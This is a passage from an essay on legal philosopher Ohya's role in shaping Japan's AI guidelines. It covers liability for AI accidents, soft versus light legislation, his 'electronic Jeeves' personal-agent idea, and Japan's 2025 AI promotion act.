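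The secretariat's proposals use the English phrase "Liability Gap" twice, but give the idea a smaller role than Ohya, who had offered the gap as the reason for having principles at all. Both passages discuss reducing liability for users who rely on certified AI or follow the utilization principles, and add that the developer or service provider should then take on a suitable share so that no gap opens. Hirano also warned the meeting where Ohya raised the gap that accidents no designer could foresee might leave a blank space in responsibility. In both 2017 and 2018, the conference still listed the distribution of responsibility as a subject for future study.

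At the subcommittee's second meeting, later in 2016, Ohya asked for a clearer direction for the principle of ethics. He proposed making humanity its central value and explicitly naming individual autonomy and equality as guides. The secretariat then proposed putting "the value of humanity" at the centre of the principle, alongside dignity and autonomy. The final text moved humanity to the explanation and kept the principle's April 2016 wording.

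Others had made similar points. Shimpo had already called for a "humanity first" idea, and Shigeo Kawashima, a media scholar, had written to the secretariat about discrimination caused by biased data. The guidelines' final wording is closer to Kawashima's point than to Ohya's general mention of equality. Ohya may have strengthened these passages, but he can't have been their only source.

On 15 December 2016 he attended the second plenary meeting, where Maruyama, Tanizaki and others discussed how to divide responsibility between developers and users. He had written a paper on this subject ten months earlier, but the minutes record no remark by him. This survey of his remarks covers the January 2017 paper and those minutes, but not the minutes of meetings from January 2017 to August 2019, where he may well have said more.

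### Accountability and Ohya's 2016 position

Of the nine principles for developers, accountability comes closest to Ohya's call in February 2016 for two-way communication between specialists and the public. Under this principle, developers explain their systems to users and seek the views of those affected.

The resemblance does not prove authorship. Accountability was already among the eight principles of April 2016, and no remark by Ohya on accountability is recorded at the meeting that discussed them. When the secretariat proposed in December that developers should hold a dialogue with stakeholders, it cited the founding tenets of the Partnership on AI, an American industry body, and did not cite any member of the conference.

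The principle also does not address much of his worry about legitimacy. It would give the dead pedestrian's family an explanation of how the taxi's software works and perhaps a chance to comment on it, but it would not give them a person who answers for the death.

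## What Ohya said about AI rules outside the conference

In 2018, at a council run by the Cabinet Office, Ohya returned to the question of who is responsible for an accident. The council was to draw on existing texts, including the ministry's Development Guidelines, and write principles for a human-centric AI society that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD. Sudo chaired this council as well, and Hirano, Hori, Matsuo and Maruyama sat on it. The Cabinet Office published long minutes with the speaker's name above every remark, so Ohya's reasoning is much easier to follow in them than in the ministry's digests. However, his remarks to the council don't prove that he argued the same way at the ministry.

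### Rules before the first accident

According to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the first meeting on 8 May, Ohya said that by "regulation" he meant everything from binding law to industry self-regulation, and even no rules at all. He said the choice should depend on what a risk threatens and how quickly the rules have to respond.

He also thought people could be too wary of legislation, citing drones as an example. Japan had few rules for them until one was found on the roof of the prime minister's office in April 2015, and parliament restricted drone flights that same year. Ohya didn't go into this history, but he argued that when something goes wrong with an unregulated technology, very strict rules can arrive all at once and take great effort to loosen. Democracies are prone to this because voters react to risks they did not expect. He therefore saw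 an early law, mild enough not to deter anyone, as a sensible defence. For the driverless taxi, that could mean passing a modest law on compensation before the first death, to help avoid a ban soon afterwards.

By then the ministry had chosen soft law for both its sets of guidelines. Ohya did not object to soft law, but his argument suggests that relying on it alone has a drawback, because voluntary guidelines may leave room for a harsher law later.

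Later in the meeting the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, said that companies such as Google and Amazon ignored the OECD's discussions and made their own rules. Ohya agreed, but pointed out that other governments would dismiss a proposal that openly favoured Japanese industry. He said that internationally Japan needed fine-sounding principles (きれいごと) that also served its interests as far as possible and could compete with those of the EU, which has many votes. His unusually frank account of what such documents are for also applies to the Development Guidelines, which the ministry wrote for an international audience too.

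### Foreseeing harm and stopping it

On 1 June, when the council was discussing what would make a society "AI-ready", Ohya gave a presentation on responsibility. According to the minutes, he began with "accidents will happen" (じこはおこるさ), the title of a song from the Japanese version of *Thomas & Friends*. In his view, a society is ready for AI when it has settled in advance who will bear the losses.

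Without such an arrangement, the victim bears them simply for being the one who got hurt. Ohya thought the public would not accept this. He pointed out that drivers are about as likely to cause a careless accident as to suffer from one, yet people had supported heavier penalties for negligent driving, apparently because they pictured themselves as the victim.

Liability rules also help prevent harm, because people take more care when they know they may have to pay for it. But under the fault principle they pay only if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and Ohya argued that AI makes both conditions harder to meet. In 2016 he had already pointed out that it is difficult to foresee what a learning system will do. He now added that networked systems can act too fast for anyone to stop them. When messenger boys carried stock orders on paper, a trader who noticed a mistake could run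 after the boy, but automated trading leaves no time for that.

In the taxi case, somebody watching from a control room would not have had time to intervene. Human supervision under the controllability principle in the Development Guidelines has the same problem, though another AI might be quick enough to intervene. Ohya did not mention the principle.

In 2016 he had presented objective negligence and strict liability as signs that existing law could handle AI. Now he said that the fault principle might break down and that society would have to design something new. The change is smaller than it sounds, since all his options already existed. They ranged from a revised fault rule to criminal penalties, and included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and strict liability, as for nuclear damage. He acknowledged more openly than before that strict liability discourages an activity, because people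 must be prepared to pay for all the harm it causes. He wanted the choice to depend on what was at stake, with more intervention for threats to life than for threats to money, and more freedom in a laboratory than on a street.

He only briefly raised his earlier worry about legitimacy. He said that human decisions are opaque too, but people accept them because humans can explain themselves and take responsibility, figuratively by committing seppuku, and AI can do neither.

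Maruyama had just told the council to give general AI a low priority. Ohya accepted that but didn't want the rules to exclude general AI entirely. He argued that if they did, companies would call their products general AI and the government would have to prove otherwise. He cited the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that lawyers must look at the law as a bad man would. Ohya's reasoning is a practical argument for the broad definition of AI in the Development Guidelines.

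Cabinet Office officials took up Ohya's main point. Their draft for the next meeting, on 5 July, described a society in which nobody has to suffer in silence after an unforeseen AI accident, for example because it is reasonably clear how responsibility is divided. According to the July minutes, the officials attributed this to the previous discussion without naming anyone, but Ohya had used the same expression for suffering in silence (泣き寝入り) in his presentation. The draft also listed people with bad intentions under ethics, and Hirano used the remark about Holmes to object that such people ignore ethics and respond only to law.

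### The valet who decides for his master

On 15 December 2018 Ohya gave a talk for RIKEN, a national research institute. A full transcript and slides exist under the title *自律・代理・信頼* (2018), roughly "autonomy, agency and trust". In the talk, he explored an idea rather than proposing text for any guidelines.

Ohya's main example was Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories about Bertie Wooster, a rich and foolish young man. In one story a swindler is about to get away with a case containing a pearl necklace. Jeeves slips the case out of a coat pocket while helping with the coat, rather than warning Bertie, to avoid a scene. He gives Bertie what Bertie would want if he understood the situation, and over time Bertie stops trying to manage on his own and comes to enjoy being run by his servant. Ohya asked how different Bertie is from people who let Amazon suggest their books and a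 news app choose their news.

Bertie formally has the authority, since he can dismiss Jeeves, but Jeeves makes the decisions. This is awkward for the law, which in Ohya's account guides people by letting them foresee the consequences of their own choices. This guidance works only if the rules are clear and people can avoid breaking them, and he thought modern life had become too complicated for many people to do so.

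People could leave decisions to companies that anticipate their wishes, much as voters leave them to members of parliament. But voters can remove a politician who guesses wrong, while the big technology companies answer to their shareholders. Governments could also steer people gently, for instance by making salad the default side dish instead of fries. Ohya thought this became dangerous where citizens can't replace the government, and gave China's planned social credit system as an example. The EU's data protection law instead gives individuals more control over their data, but they may be no better able to use it.

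Ohya himself proposed an electronic Jeeves, a personal AI agent controlled by its user. He credited Hiroshi Nakagawa, a RIKEN researcher on the Cabinet Office's council, with the view that only such agents could help consumers facing contracts tailored by AI. In P. G. Wodehouse's stories, Bertie Wooster can rely on his valet Jeeves because Jeeves depends on him for a job, and Ohya thought an agent in a similar position would serve its user's interests. The user would become a kind of manager. For example, if a shopper had decided to boycott a company but couldn't remember which products it made, the agent would point them out in the shop, and the shopper would still decide whether to buy them.

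In the 2018 talk, Ohya suggested that the law could treat a human being and the AI supporting them as one individual. He argued that the individual in law had never been quite the same as a human being, because it used to stand for a household headed by a man. The AI would become part of its user's legal person, and the user would presumably answer for what it does, though Ohya didn't say so explicitly. In his 2016 paper, by contrast, the machine itself might become a legal person and owe the damages.

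That would provide a human who answers for the machine, but only where the machine belongs to somebody in this way. It doesn't help with the taxi, because the passenger has no control over the driving software. The comparison with Jeeves is also weakened by the fact that Bertie can dismiss him but is a poor judge of how well Jeeves serves him, and Ohya started from the premise that people can no longer judge such things reliably. He conceded that most people would get their agents from a company and that somebody would have to oversee this. He thought this oversight would be easier than controlling a state or a technology giant, since each user would have only one agent to watch and many people have managed staff. But the company supplying the agent could well be one of those giants.

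### The 2024 interview

Ohya discussed the guidelines more directly in *法哲学の視点でAIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the viewpoint of legal philosophy"), an interview by Kaoru Suzuki for Keio's Cyber Civilization Research Center. The text is undated, but he described the EU's AI Act as close to adoption and the AI Guidelines for Business as almost finished, so the interview probably took place in early 2024, before the guidelines came out on 19 April. He was speaking from memory to a non-specialist and got some details wrong.

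Ohya explained why a legal philosopher served on these bodies. Most legal scholars interpret existing statutes, he said, and there was no statute on AI. General AI, which people then expected around 2040 or 2050, didn't exist either. Somebody had to develop concepts for things that weren't there yet, and he saw that as a legal philosopher's job. This is plausible, but the explanation comes from Ohya rather than the ministry.

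He said that many people in the Japanese debate favoured soft law because the technology moves fast and amending a Japanese statute could easily take ten years. The ministry had made a similar argument on 31 July 2018, when the head of its policy institute presented the draft utilization principles to the Cabinet Office's council. According to the minutes, the official expected AI progress to keep accelerating and thought that voluntary principles would also suit industry.

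Ohya said that officials draw up such guidelines by bringing together companies, consumer groups, engineers, lawyers and economists and looking for a text that everyone can more or less accept. He said one could call the result either a half-measure or balanced. Both descriptions fit the Development Guidelines, since the word "ensure" and most of the plans for securing compliance were cut before publication.

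Ohya doubted how far the big American technology companies, which critics accuse of doing as they please, would follow guidelines that nobody can enforce. Kitano had made a similar complaint in 2018. Microsoft, IBM and Google sent speakers to the council that July, but the speakers mainly presented their own companies' principles.

In 2018 Ohya had recommended light legislation before anything went wrong. In the interview he said that Japan saw no need for a law as long as guidelines worked. He may have changed his mind, but he was describing the country's position without saying whether he agreed with it.

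### Nursery places and prison sentences

Ohya was more definite about which decisions officials can hand over to AI. He wanted a clear line because some local authorities were afraid even to use automatic transcription, while others were using AI eagerly without noticing the problems.

Ohya thought it acceptable for a computer to allocate nursery places because the criteria are explicit and the rest is calculation. Families get fixed numbers of points for circumstances such as having a single parent or a working parent, and those with the most points have priority. Staff used to spend days working out the allocation that would satisfy families best, but a computer does it almost at once.

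Criminal sentencing is different, because judges have discretion and every case involves facts that no database contains. Ohya had heard that Japanese courts already used a system that finds similar cases and shows the usual range of sentences. He thought AI should only assist in this way, with a human making the final decision, and said the draft business guidelines reflected this idea.

The line is harder to apply to cases that fall between these two. Ohya also suggested that AI could screen out X-rays that are clearly normal, so that doctors could concentrate on the rest. But reading an X-ray is not a matter of adding up points, and if no doctor looks at the images the AI removes, the AI makes the final decision on them. Ohya himself raised a similar difficulty about the tax agency, which uses AI to select returns for investigation. He said it might be discrimination if the AI took people's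 occupations into account.

### The business guidelines and the 2025 act

Ohya said he was working on the merged guidelines but did not say which parts. He was also involved in separate discussions at the ministry's Administrative Management Bureau about AI in public administration.

Ohya remembered the AI Guidelines for Business as a merger of two texts, the communications ministry's guidelines on AI use and the economy ministry's guidelines on contracts involving AI. But the document replaced three sets of guidelines: the communications ministry's Development Guidelines and Utilization Guidelines, and the economy ministry's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles.

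The contract guidelines, which an economy ministry official explained to the Cabinet Office's council in May 2018, instead offered companies a range of possible terms for sharing data and developing AI, for example on who owns the rights when a start-up builds an algorithm from a large company's data. Ohya also said that the ministries had written their texts two or three years earlier. That fits the governance guidelines, which date from 2021 and 2022, better than the contract guidelines of 2018, so he probably meant the governance guidelines and gave the wrong name. He made a smaller mistake in dating the Cabinet Office's principles to 2018. The council began work that year, but the government adopted the principles in March 2019.

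The two ministries have continued to revise the business guidelines, and published version 1.1 in March 2025.

Suzuki asked whether Japan might regulate AI by statute as the EU does. Ohya didn't expect it in the near future, but he thought the EU's AI law might eventually force Japan to follow, as EU privacy law had when Japan tightened its own law so that personal data could keep flowing from Europe.

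In May 2025, parliament passed an act to promote the development and use of AI. It creates an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a basic plan and companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with official measures. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice, but the act contains no fines or other penalties.

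Ohya was therefore wrong if he meant that Japan would pass no AI statute soon. But Suzuki had asked about a law like the EU's, and the 2025 act is very different. Earlier in the interview, Ohya had described hard law as rules backed by penalties such as fines, and by that definition the act isn't hard law for companies. It is closer to the light legislation he had recommended in 2018, except that it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an AI system causes an accident, so the pedestrian's family would still have to rely on existing liability law.
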